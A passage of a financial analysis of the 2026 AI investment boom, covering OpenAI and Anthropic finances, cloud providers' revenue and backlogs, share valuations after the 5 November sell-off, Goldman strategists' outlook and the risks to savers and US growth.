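Faster adoption and a 60% share for owners would together bring the total to about $18 trillion, enough to cover the $17 trillion count. Reaching $27 trillion would take roughly the 60% share plus half of the worldwide gain. 赵 describes an optimistic case from the note that uses all four changes, including the 50% worldwide share. None of these changes is absurd, but investors who rely on several at once are paying prices that assume a very good outcome.

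The comparison also favours AI companies because the $9 trillion is the gain to US companies in general, and banks, retailers and manufacturers would keep some of it. Wilson and Chang thought the most plausible optimistic scenarios were those in which AI companies keep an unusually large share of the profit for a long time.

On the other hand, the 15-year cut-off may be too strict. If the extra $1.8 trillion a year lasted forever, the rough total would rise by $7 trillion. A cut-off makes sense only if competition has eroded the gain by then.

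AI could still repay the cost of the data centres even if investors have overpaid for the shares. In November 2025 Wilson and Chang's baseline estimate of AI's benefits was $8 trillion. That was less than the $19 trillion rise in market value, but they concluded that it was enough to justify current and expected capex. The baseline has since risen to $9 trillion, while capex forecasts have risen by about half. The consensus forecast of $5.3 trillion more capex by 2030 is still below $9 trillion, but by then owners will also have to start replacing the chips they bought in 2025 and 2026.

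### What AI developers earn

OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI directly, so their accounts are the best place to see whether customers will pay for it. In the third quarter of 2026 they reported:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Compared with a year earlier | almost 3 times | 12 times |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
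| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The OpenAI figures come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), and the Anthropic figures from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The adjusted figures mainly leave out the cost of paying staff in shares, which was another $2.6 billion at OpenAI, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Without adjustment, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It blamed expensive short-term computing contracts and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

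Anthropic's net losses look far worse, at $23.3 billion in the third quarter and $80.7 billion in the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Most of the third-quarter loss came from a rise in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. This is roughly the reverse of the gains Alphabet and Amazon recorded on their stakes, and it is little evidence of whether selling AI is profitable.

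Companies often quote annualized revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that its annualized revenue was $14 billion in February. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September.

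OpenAI's figure disappointed investors, who had heard $70 billion a few weeks earlier. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) treats the difference as a $20 billion shortfall, but *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces it to how the companies count sales. Anthropic counts everything customers pay when they buy its models through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Investors had scaled OpenAI's figure up to make it comparable with Anthropic's. If this is right, OpenAI had no $20 billion shortfall, and Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks.

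The two companies' combined revenue of $27 billion covered about 70% of their operating costs in the third quarter, up from 67% in the second. Investors paid the rest. Much of the spending goes on developing the next models, so a growing company might reasonably run at a loss for a while. But OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs, and its loss grew during the quarter even though its revenue rose by almost half.

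Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments. If the $895.4 billion came due evenly over seven years, Anthropic would owe $128 billion a year, nearly twice its current annualized revenue. At its recent growth rate, its annualized revenue would pass $128 billion within six months, but if growth stopped, Anthropic couldn't make the payments.

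### Cloud revenue and who is behind it

Cloud companies are already making good money. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, 55% more than a year earlier, and that growth had sped up for twelve quarters in a row. Sean (2026), in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*, compares the three largest providers:

| July–September 2026 | Amazon (AWS) | Microsoft (Azure) | Google Cloud |
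|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $46.0 billion | about $33 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Growth in a year | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Operating margin | 38.7% | not published | 36.2% |
| Backlog | about $578 billion | $677 billion | $560.8 billion |

(The Azure revenue is from Haranas, because Microsoft doesn't publish it in dollars. Microsoft's backlog covers all its business customers, including those that buy Office software.)

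Together the three took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion more a year. That is 38 cents of new yearly revenue for each dollar of the hyperscalers' 2025 capex. At a 37% margin, it leaves about 14 cents of profit after depreciation, a respectable return. This estimate is crude, because some of the capex serves Meta's and Google's advertising businesses and some of the revenue is unrelated to AI, but it gives a rough target for 2027. To earn the same return on the much larger capex of 2026, the three would have to increase their yearly revenue by about $290 billion, or about two-thirds.

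The backlog, which is the value of contracts that customers have signed for services they haven't yet received, makes this look achievable. Just over 55% of Google Cloud's backlog is due within two years. That is about $154 billion a year, compared with its current annualized revenue of $123 billion. All three providers also said they couldn't add capacity as fast as customers were signing up for it.

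But a large part of the backlog comes from a few AI developers. Anthropic alone had committed to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that about 45% of its backlog came from OpenAI. If all of Anthropic's purchases were from these three providers, the two developers would account for roughly two-fifths of the providers' combined $1.8 trillion backlog. Oracle may depend on OpenAI even more. Steve Eisman, an investor who bet against US mortgages before 2008, says OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog of roughly $600 billion. Neely (2026) repeats this figure in *Your AI supplier's concentration risk is your risk* without vouching for it.

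Current revenue is concentrated too. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That was 11% of Microsoft's revenue and about as much as OpenAI took in from all its customers. Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (August 2026) bases its figure on an analysis of Microsoft's filings.

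OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $38 billion of operating costs in the third quarter, nearly as much as the $39 billion increase in the three providers' revenue over a year. They can't have supplied all of that increase, because they also pay staff and other suppliers and were already buying computing in 2025. But they could easily have supplied a third or more of it, partly with money from their investors. The cloud companies' good returns therefore depend partly on investors continuing to fund OpenAI.

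Shareholders seem to know this. Cape Fear Advisors note that on 8 October, the day the *Financial Times* reported OpenAI's lower annualized revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6% and NVIDIA's 3%, although none of the three had announced anything about OpenAI.

### How much businesses get from AI, and how much they pay

Most of the future revenue will have to come from business customers, and they are buying more. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter and now makes up more than half of its total, so businesses accounted for at least three-quarters of its growth. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying for Microsoft's Copilot assistant by usage rose more than 75% in the quarter.

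More companies use AI than can point to a benefit from it. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39% saw any effect on operating profit, and most of those put it below 5%. Economists including Nicholas Bloom surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and reported in February 2026 that about 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Goldman found that only 11% of companies put a number on the productivity gains from particular uses of AI, according to Newsquawk.

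These results are discouraging but somewhat out of date, since both surveys came before most of the improvements of 2026. The executives in Bloom's survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Goldman's baseline requires about that much every year.

Jim Covello, who also works in research at Goldman, is more pessimistic than Wilson and Chang. In *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a Goldman podcast from June, he called the economics of AI more questionable than two years before, because business buyers, model developers and hyperscalers had yet to show returns on their spending. The later cloud results weaken his claim about hyperscalers, though less so if some of the cloud revenue is money from OpenAI's investors.

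Ben Snider estimates that running AI models costs S&P 500 companies less than 0.5% of their revenue, or under $100 billion out of roughly $20 trillion a year. Optimists can take this as a sign that large companies have barely begun to pay for AI. If it saved them 5% of revenue, they could pay four times as much and still come out well ahead. But the estimate also fits the pessimistic view, because the world's richest companies are choosing to spend this little four years after ChatGPT.

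Low spending can also reflect low prices, so 0.5% may be a poor measure of how much companies use AI. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but higher usage added around $6 billion. So far, customers have responded to lower prices by using far more AI. That supports the optimistic reading, though one developer's sales are limited evidence about 500 companies.

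The required increase is still large. If hyperscalers kept spending at their 2026 rate, their depreciation would eventually approach $777 billion a year, and customers would have to cover it. If S&P 500 companies paid half and consumers, smaller firms and foreign customers paid the rest, the S&P 500 companies' half would equal about 2% of their revenue, or an eighth of their profit, before any savings or extra sales from AI. A finance director can ignore a cost of 0.5% of revenue but will want proof of savings before paying 2%. 东方财富网 reports that Snider's team wants managers to pay more attention to how they will fund such spending.

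### What better models add to the case

AI improved much faster in 2026 than many forecasters had expected. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. This is a good reason to raise estimates of future revenue, because AI companies could charge part of a salary for a model that completes a day's work, rather than the price of a software subscription for one that only answers questions. The progress also makes the faster adoption and higher productivity in Wilson and Chang's optimistic cases more likely.

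Programming gives the clearest evidence that better models bring in money. Anthropic built much of its business on coding tools, and its revenue grew twelvefold in a year as the tools improved. If revenue from AI tools for other office work grows the same way, $9 trillion will look much too low.

But revenue doesn't follow capability closely. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% while its models were still improving. Proving a famous theorem brings in almost no revenue. Companies also have to reorganise work and check results before they save anything, which is probably why the survey results lag so far behind what the models can do. When every leading developer improves at once, customers get better products, but no single developer can charge more. Rapid progress is therefore stronger evidence that AI will be useful than that its suppliers will be profitable.

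### Who keeps the gain

Suppose AI saves an insurer $100 on a batch of claims and costs the developer $15 to run. If only one model could do the work, its developer could charge almost $100. If three models do it equally well, their developers undercut each other to win business, and the price falls towards $15 plus a modest profit. The insurer then keeps about $80. But other insurers can buy the same models, so competition for customers lowers premiums and most of the $80 goes to policyholders. The economy gains as much as it would with only one model, but the developer and the insurer keep little of it.

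Customers are already trying to bring this about. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in July that AI models "are an input". Microsoft sells its customers a choice of models. Dane and Cho, who manage investments at Goldman, toured US technology companies and report in *Inside the AI Value Chain* (2026) that most executives expected several winners. Dina reports that OpenAI won back growth partly by cutting prices aggressively.

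Cheaper computing can hurt data-centre owners even when demand is booming. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, lasts five years and sells 30 million units of computing a year at $1 each. Ignoring power and staff, its annual revenue is $30 million and its depreciation is $20 million. Then better chips allow a competitor to charge 50 cents. The older data centre has to match that price, so its revenue falls to $15 million and it loses $5 million a year. Even if customers then bought three times as much computing, raising total spending by half, the new data centres would get the extra business and the old one would still lose money.

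The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that US innovators had kept only about 2% of the total benefit of their innovations since 1948, and that consumers had received most of the rest. But that average includes many inventions that were easy to copy. Frontier AI models and their data centres cost billions of dollars, which should keep out more competitors. Wilson and Chang write that it "remains to be seen" how well such barriers will protect today's leaders.

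In late 2026, profit margins were still highest among the companies furthest from the final customer. NVIDIA's operating margin was 67%, the large cloud businesses that report a margin earned between 36% and 39%, Anthropic earned 15% on its adjusted measure, and OpenAI lost more than a dollar for each dollar of sales. Covello argues that chipmakers can't remain the only ones to benefit, because customers who never earn a return will stop buying.

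Investors can easily overlook this when they value each company separately, a mistake Wilson and Chang called a "fallacy of aggregation" in their November 2025 note. A customer's dollar may pass from Anthropic to Google and then to a chipmaker, and all three count it as revenue, but they can't all keep it as profit. If chip prices fall, cloud companies' costs fall, but they keep the savings only if competition doesn't force them to lower their prices.

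## Whether share prices already allow for lower profits

A fall in profits hurts shareholders less if they expected it and paid less for their shares. The S&P 500 peaked on 6 October 2026, and by early December it was about 7% lower. AI infrastructure shares had lost 22%, while the rest of the index had gained 7%. These figures are consistent only if the AI group made up nearly half of the index in October, so it probably includes the hyperscalers. Companies had reported third-quarter profits 37% above those of a year earlier. Investors were clearly paying less for each dollar of AI profit than before, but it is harder to tell whether prices had fallen enough to allow for lower profits.

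### What the valuation measures show

On 5 November the S&P 500 closed at 7,354. Whether that is cheap or expensive depends almost entirely on which profits the price is divided by:

| Measure of profit | Profit per share | P/E at 7,354 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's forecast for 2027 | about $414 | 18 |
| Goldman's forecast for 2026 | about $351 | 21 |
| Joachim Klement's long-run trend | about $220 | 33 |
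| Ten-year average after inflation (CAPE) | about $190 | 39 |

The last two amounts are rough estimates. The trend figure is Goldman's forecast for 2026, reduced to trend using Klement's finding that profits were almost 60% above it. The ten-year average is calculated from June's CAPE of about 41 and index level of around 7,500, then adjusted for the high profits companies have reported since.

The figure in the 2027 row is close to the usual forward P/E, which was 22 in January and 21 in June. By that measure shares became cheaper in 2026, even though the index was still up for the year. CAPE barely moved. 赵 reports from Goldman's June note that it had been higher only in late 1999 and 2000.

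Shares trade at 18 times forecast profits but have a CAPE of 39, which is based on average profits over the past ten years. Nearly all of the gap exists because analysts expect companies to earn a little over twice that average. CAPE is the better guide only if profits drop back towards their old trend.

The hyperscalers' shares look most expensive when measured by free cash flow. In mid-November the large US hyperscalers traded at about 19.7 times forecast profit, so next year's forecast profit per share was about 5.1% of the share price. Their free-cash-flow yield was probably below zero, since S&P Global Ratings expected the six largest to spend more than they took in during both 2026 and 2027. EconoTimes also reports that valuations are below their historical ranges and that leading cloud companies have negative cash flow.

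Cash flow counts the whole cost of a data centre at once, so it understates how well the companies are doing if they will use the new capacity for a long time and won't need to build it again. Profit overstates how well they are doing if they have to keep buying chips at this pace just to stay competitive.

In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, judged US shares about as expensive as at the dot-com peak when measured against past profits, but less expensive against expected profits. It thought the risk of a sharp correction had increased. The International Monetary Fund warned the same month that the prices of shares and other risky assets were well above the values it estimated with its models. Over the following year profit forecasts rose faster than share prices, so shares became cheaper relative to expected profits.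 This eased concern about valuations only among people who trusted the forecasts.

### Interest rates or doubts about profit

A lower multiple doesn't prove that investors expect profits to fall. They also pay less for shares when bonds offer more, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5.3% in October. At 18 times forecast profit, shares earn about 5.6% of their price, which is not much more than a bond that carries far less risk. (Profits can grow, though, while a bond's payments are fixed.)

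But higher interest rates tend to lower nearly all share prices, and the index rose outside AI infrastructure. Rates may have hurt AI shares more than others, because much of their value depends on distant profits and the companies need to borrow. Even so, a gap of 29 percentage points in two months is hard to explain without new doubts about AI spending and the profit it brings.

The worst day of the autumn supports the same conclusion. AI shares crashed on 5 November even though the ten-year yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84%, which by itself should have helped them.

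### The fall of 5 November

The S&P 500 lost 4.4% that day and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%. In *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020*, Ehsan (2026) puts the loss for the Nasdaq-100 alone at $2.3 trillion and says that nobody had announced bad news.

Most outlets blamed the AI stock sell-off on the midterm elections of 3 November. According to Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), Democratic victories across the country raised the possibility that governments would force pauses in building data centres, which voters of both parties associate with higher power bills. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) gives the same explanation. Fewer data centres would mean fewer orders for chips and electrical equipment, so investors were worried about future profits.

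The timing doesn't fit that account well. Investors knew most of the election results by Wednesday, when the S&P 500 had its best day in three months, and the crash came on Thursday. Associated Press also mentions the cost of borrowing and talk of a bubble, which had been worrying investors in AI shares for months. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points in Tech Rout* adds that investors were taking profits on some of the year's biggest winners. The elections probably gave nervous shareholders a reason to sell, but would have mattered less if AI shares hadn't already risen so far.

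The fund manager David Bahnsen told Kiplinger that technology valuations had become "completely disconnected from reality". That describes a valuation bubble, which is hard to reconcile with forward multiples of 18 or 20. His complaint makes more sense if the profit forecasts are unrealistic.

Investors didn't treat all AI companies alike:

| Company | What it does | Share price on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
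| Sandisk | Sells memory | −22.3% |
| Micron | Sells memory | −17.5% |
| AMD | Sells processors | −17.3% |
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI chips | −9.8% |
| NVIDIA | Sells AI chips | −9.3% |
| GE Vernova | Sells power equipment | −7.5% |
| Meta | Hyperscaler | −4.0% |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | −3.6% |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | −2.2% |

These three hyperscalers fell by less than the S&P 500, while the memory makers, whose profits depend most on a shortage, fell the most. That order makes sense if investors feared a slowdown in construction, because the companies that pay for data centres would at least save cash. The memory makers had also gained the most, with Micron's shares tripling during the year and Sandisk's quadrupling.

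In a June note, Goldman warned that the market was becoming more sensitive to any news that challenged optimism about AI, and suggested staying invested while buying put options, which pay out when prices fall. Individual share prices were already swinging more by then, but they weren't moving together, so one company's fall offset another's rise and the index stayed fairly calm. On 5 November all eleven sectors of the S&P 500 fell, so gains in some no longer offset losses in others.

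The same note compared 2026 with the late 1990s and found mostly differences. Technology investment was even higher relative to the economy in 2026, but profit margins hadn't started to fall, the corporate sector as a whole wasn't short of money, and lenders weren't demanding much extra interest from risky companies. By November, though, lenders were looking harder at how companies would fund AI capital spending and were charging AI-related borrowers more, according to *Market Pulse November* from Goldman's asset management business (Tse, Tousley and Guenther, 2026).

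### Jensen Huang's departure and return

NVIDIA announced on 12 November, a week after the crash, that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned and that Colette Kress, the finance chief, would take over for the time being. Reuters reported the resignation in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026).

NVIDIA's shares fell 4.3% that day, but AMD's and Broadcom's rose by about 6%. Investors apparently expected NVIDIA's rivals to gain from its trouble, which would require customers to keep buying AI chips. Members of Congress called for tighter limits on chip exports to China, but NVIDIA's revenue forecast already excluded sales of data-centre processors there, which limited the threat to its profits.

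Shares fell sharply again on 20 November, three days after NVIDIA reported that its revenue had doubled. The S&P 500 lost 3.7%, and the Nasdaq Composite was now down for the year, according to the Associated Press's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026).

On 23 November the board reinstated Huang as CEO. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* that its chair had ruled this out only the previous Wednesday. The directors said they were satisfied with his "candor and ability" and, after hearing from senior US officials, were confident that he posed no risk to national security. The Nasdaq-100 rose more than 6% that day. Troise reports in *AI rout drags Wall Street lower, S&P 500 slumps 2.7%* that AI shares were falling again by 25 November.

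The Nasdaq-100 fell more than 4% in November and ended the month about 13% below its October peak, though it was still up about 7% for the year (EconoTimes, *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak*, 2026).

Huang's eleven days out of his job cannot have changed anyone's estimate of AI profits in 2028 much. Yet a 6% rise in the Nasdaq-100 is worth roughly as much as the index lost on 5 November. Such large price moves, with so little connection to profits, are a reason not to treat a few weeks of share prices as a careful forecast.

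### "Finding Value in Growth"

Oppenheimer published his outlook for 2027 in the middle of all this, under the title "Finding Value in Growth". He expected the AI capex boom to peak and profit growth to fall by about half or more in most of the world. 金融界 gives the forecasts:

| Market | Profit growth in 2026 | Profit growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 32% | 16% |
| Europe | 24% | 8% |
| Japan | 22% | 13% |
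| Asia-Pacific excluding Japan | 77% | 30% |

By a peak he meant that capex would do less to raise profits, and not that companies would spend less money.

He described 2026 as a rare year in which shares rose in every region, ending more than a decade of US leadership. Technology profits helped, as did high oil prices, which lifted commodity producers. AI spending had also benefited industrial companies and other businesses with heavy equipment that doesn't quickly become obsolete. He said all these boosts were now fading.

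He nevertheless recommended buying growth shares, including the US hyperscalers. His first reason was price. P/Es around the world had fallen close to their 35-year average, and he thought they already reflected much of the coming slowdown. At 19.7 times forecast profit, the hyperscalers were cheaper than makers of food and household goods, which investors usually buy for safety. The hyperscalers also had little debt for their size.

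Fast-growing companies are easy to find when overall profits are growing by 32%, but become scarcer when the rate drops to 16%. EconoTimes reports that Goldman also expected investors to pay a premium for companies that still grow quickly. Goldman's twelve-month target for the S&P 500 was still 8,700.

The list of growth shares also included companies that earn money by using or selling AI, and "power plays", which supply data centres with electricity. Oppenheimer paired them with defensive choices: health care, companies that regularly buy back a lot of their own shares, and European utilities and telecoms. He also liked British property companies and retailers, which would benefit if bond yields and oil prices fell.

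Some of the risks he named were regional. He advised holding fewer European shares than usual because of government debt and a crowded political calendar. He was neutral on emerging markets and on Asia outside Japan, where the indexes depend heavily on South Korean and Taiwanese memory-chip shares, which makes them volatile. He preferred the US and Japan. For AI, he named rising depreciation and borrowing costs, as well as electricity supply, which was becoming the new bottleneck for data centres.

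### Whether the advice fits the August warning

In August Oppenheimer said that technology valuations looked reasonable but that profits might not last. In November he recommended hyperscalers partly because they were cheap relative to forecast profits. But a low multiple offers little reassurance if those profits are in doubt. A share priced at 19.7 times forecast profit would be at 24.6 times actual profit if profit fell 20% short of the forecast, and at 28.1 times if it fell 30% short.

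Oppenheimer's advice is easier to defend if he was mostly worried about chipmakers. As far as press accounts show, his list of growth shares didn't include chipmakers, and his caution about Asian indexes was about memory chips. He was telling clients to own the companies that buy chips instead of those that sell them. In August he had likewise said that investors doubted hardware profits because hardware is cyclical.

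Hyperscalers' profits are less exposed to a slowdown in capex because most of their revenue comes from customers outside the group. Alphabet, for example, earned about $40 billion of operating income in the third quarter, and its cloud business took in $30.7 billion of revenue. If cloud revenue had been 10% lower and costs had stayed the same, operating income would have fallen by about $3 billion, or 8%. A similar shortfall across the group would raise its multiple from 19.7 to a little over 21, which isn't alarming. Even a 30% drop in cloud revenue would raise it only to about 26.

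Depreciation is the bigger problem. The forward P/E uses only the next twelve months' earnings, so it leaves out most of the cost of the data centres that the companies are building. Alphabet's capex is already about six times its depreciation, so its depreciation could easily double within a couple of years. Unless the new equipment brought in more revenue, that would reduce operating income by about a fifth and raise a multiple of 19.7 to about 25. The hyperscalers are therefore cheap only if their cloud revenue keeps growing. It has been growing very fast, but partly because AI developers spend investors' money on computing.

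Two other parts of the advice fit the August warning less well. Companies that sell power equipment depend on data-centre construction much as chipmakers do, and GE Vernova's fall on 5 November suggests that investors know this. A client who follows Oppenheimer by buying the S&P 500 also buys NVIDIA, which analysts expect to supply 21% of the index's profit growth in 2028.

Oppenheimer was also a little early. The Nasdaq-100 was about 9% below its October high when Goldman published the outlook and about 13% below it at the end of the month, though two weeks is too short a period to prove anything.

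Tse and colleagues offer some historical support, writing that markets can rally "for years past peak earnings growth". That is reassuring if growth slows from 32% to 16%, because profits are still rising. But it has little bearing on an earnings bubble, in which profits themselves peak. An investor who buys after the fastest growth needs to know whether profits will keep rising or peak too, and the two cases look the same for the first year or so.

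### What chipmakers' prices allow for

Chipmakers' share prices already allow for the largest fall in profits. NVIDIA was worth about $4.5 trillion at the end of 2025 and came close to $6 trillion in October 2026. After the fall of 5 November its shares were down 2.6% for the year, which valued the company at about $4.4 trillion. Its net profit for the quarter to October was about $65 billion, or $260 billion at a yearly rate. Its P/E was therefore about 17 on current profit, and lower on the profit the company expects next year.

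Nicholas Molodovsky's formula gives a rough estimate of how much of NVIDIA's current profit investors thought it could sustain. If a normal multiple for NVIDIA is 20, a P/E of 17 implies about 85%. If a normal multiple is 25, it implies 68%. Either is a very cautious view of a company that expects its revenue to grow by 75% in the next fiscal year.

NVIDIA's share price already allowed for a moderate fall in profit, perhaps as much as a third, but not for a fall anywhere near as large as the one telecoms equipment makers suffered in 2001. If NVIDIA's sales halved, its profit would fall by more than half, and its $4.4 trillion market value would be nearly 40 times the remaining profit.

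Micron's share price allowed for a larger fall in profit. Its operating profit was roughly twelve times as high as a year earlier, while its shares had only tripled during 2026, so profit could fall by about three-quarters before the shares returned to the multiple of profit they started the year at. That figure overstates the fall the price allowed for, because the price at the start of the year already reflected hopes of rapid growth. If Micron went back to its old markup over cost, its profit would fall by almost 90%, so even a shareholder who bought at such a low multiple could lose a lot.

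A low multiple can be misleading when it results from high chip profits, as it does in emerging markets. Tse and colleagues think investors have already priced in doubts about whether the AI boom will last, particularly in these markets, where multiples have been lower only about 10% of the time in the past 20 years. But they also expect emerging-market profits to rise 75% in 2026, or 25% without the South Korean and Taiwanese technology companies. Profits in these markets had grown only 3% a year over the previous 20 years. If share prices stay the same, a 75% rise in profit cuts the P/E by 43%. Shares there may well be good value, but they look cheap mostly because memory makers have just had their best year ever.

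## What a fall in AI profits would do to savers, the economy and AI developers

Savers usually protect themselves against a fall in share prices by also owning bonds. The best-known mix is the 60/40 portfolio, with 60% of the money in shares and 40% in bonds. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, called it "broken" on 3 August, the day of Oppenheimer's note (Slok, 2026). He thinks a fall in AI shares could now bring bonds down too.

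### Slok's case against the 60/40 portfolio

A bond pays fixed interest, so its price rises when yields on new bonds fall. In the recessions of 2001, 2008 and 2020, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, yields fell, and gains on government bonds offset part of the losses on shares. Slok argues that shares and bonds no longer follow the economy in this way. In his view, returns on shares now depend on AI, and returns on bonds depend on government debt, which will reach 175% of GDP on the projections he cites. He expects shares and bonds to lose value together if AI shares fall or investors become more worried about deficits.

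That note doesn't mention the hyperscalers' borrowing, but three days earlier, in *Higher for Longer Continues*, Slok (2026) listed that borrowing, along with inflation and fiscal problems, as a reason long-term interest rates were at their highest in 20 years. When companies and the government compete for the same lenders, both have to offer higher yields.

Nobody has a good measure of how much the hyperscalers add to bond yields. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, agree that AI debt raises yields somewhat but think the government is the main cause. Its deficit is almost $2 trillion a year, several times what the hyperscalers are borrowing. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, says the ten-year yield has risen about 1 percentage point in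 the past year and most people attribute the bulk of the rise to AI spending. He isn't sure they are right, because investors may just expect the Fed to keep rates higher.

Slok's two arguments also conflict. If hyperscalers' borrowing has pushed yields up, a collapse in AI spending would end much of that borrowing, and yields should fall. Savers would then gain on their government bonds while their shares lost value. The deficit is a better reason to worry, because a recession reduces tax revenue and the government has to borrow more.

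Apollo also has an interest in the argument. It sells private investments, which clients who have lost faith in shares and bonds might buy instead.

### What bonds would do in a recession

Bank of America's economists think a collapse in AI capex would hurt share prices, spending and jobs, and force the Fed to cut rates much as it did in earlier busts, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资越过峰值* (2026).

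The dot-com crash is the closest precedent, because falling investment caused much of the recession that followed. From 2000 to 2002 the S&P 500 lost almost 40%, including dividends, while high-quality US bonds returned about a third. A saver who started with $100 in a 60/40 portfolio and left it alone ended with about $91, compared with $62 for one who held only shares. But in 2022 shares and bonds both fell as inflation led the Fed to raise rates, and the same mix lost about 16%.

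Suppose share prices fall by 27%, as they would if profits fell 10% and the S&P 500's multiple dropped from 21 to 17. If the bonds are ten-year government bonds that yield 5%, a saver with $100 loses:

| Ten-year yield | Change in bond price | Loss on a 60/40 portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 4% | +8% | $13 |
| Stays at 5% | none | $16 |
| Rises to 6% | −7% | $19 |

The bonds would also pay $2 of interest over a year. Someone with only shares would lose $27, so the 60/40 portfolio does better even in Slok's bad case, because bonds move much less than shares. But if he is right, a gain on one part of the portfolio would no longer offset a loss on the other.

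Recent market moves give some support to each view. Yields rose in October as the S&P 500 started to fall. But yields slipped during the crash of 5 November, so government bonds gained about half a percent that day, which would have offset only a small part of the loss on shares.

Inflation is the main obstacle to a repeat of 2001, because it might make the Fed slow to cut rates. 凤凰网 reports that most economists expected the Fed to raise rates two or three more times within four months, and core inflation to still be between 2.4% and 2.7% at the end of 2027. But yields near 5% have much further to fall than they did in early 2020, when the ten-year yield was below 2%.

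Bonds could also fall along with shares for a few weeks and then recover. Slok told Patterson and Mallaby that investors using the basis trade hold almost 10% of US government bonds. In this trade, hedge funds borrow heavily to profit from small differences between the prices of bonds and bond futures. If markets become volatile, lenders demand more collateral and the funds have to sell bonds. This happened in March 2020, when government bonds briefly fell along with shares until the Fed began buying bonds.

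A hyperscaler's corporate bonds, however, could lose value because of AI. Slok (2026), in *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?*, found that hyperscalers' share of the US investment-grade bond index had risen from 2.7% to 4.8% in about a year, and thinks it could approach 10% by 2030. But 4.8% of a $40 bond holding is less than $2, so the saver would lose only about 40 cents if those bonds fell by a fifth. Most of the danger is still in the shares, because the ten largest companies make up 40% of the S&P 500 by Slok's count, or $24 of the same saver's $100.

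### How much of US growth comes from AI

GDP counts only what a country produces. If a hyperscaler buys a $100 server made in Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to US investment and subtract $100 of imports, so the purchase adds nothing to US GDP. Estimates of AI's contribution to growth differ mainly because of this:

| Estimate | Period | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slok, AI investment | Recent growth | 1.3 points |
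| Menzie Chinn, computers and software minus AI imports | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero |
| Goldman, including chip investment that official figures miss | 2027 | 0.6 points |
| Goldman, without that chip investment | 2027 | 0.2 points |

Slok's figure, from EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026), probably doesn't subtract imports. The economist Chinn subtracts them in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) and finds that imports roughly cancelled out the investment. His measure leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic, so the actual contribution to growth was somewhat above zero.

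The third quarter was also unusual because buyers were rushing to import AI equipment before a 15% US tariff on polysilicon products took effect on 4 December. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth, which still reached 4.3%. Goldman's forecasts, from Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026), are a better guide to an ordinary year.

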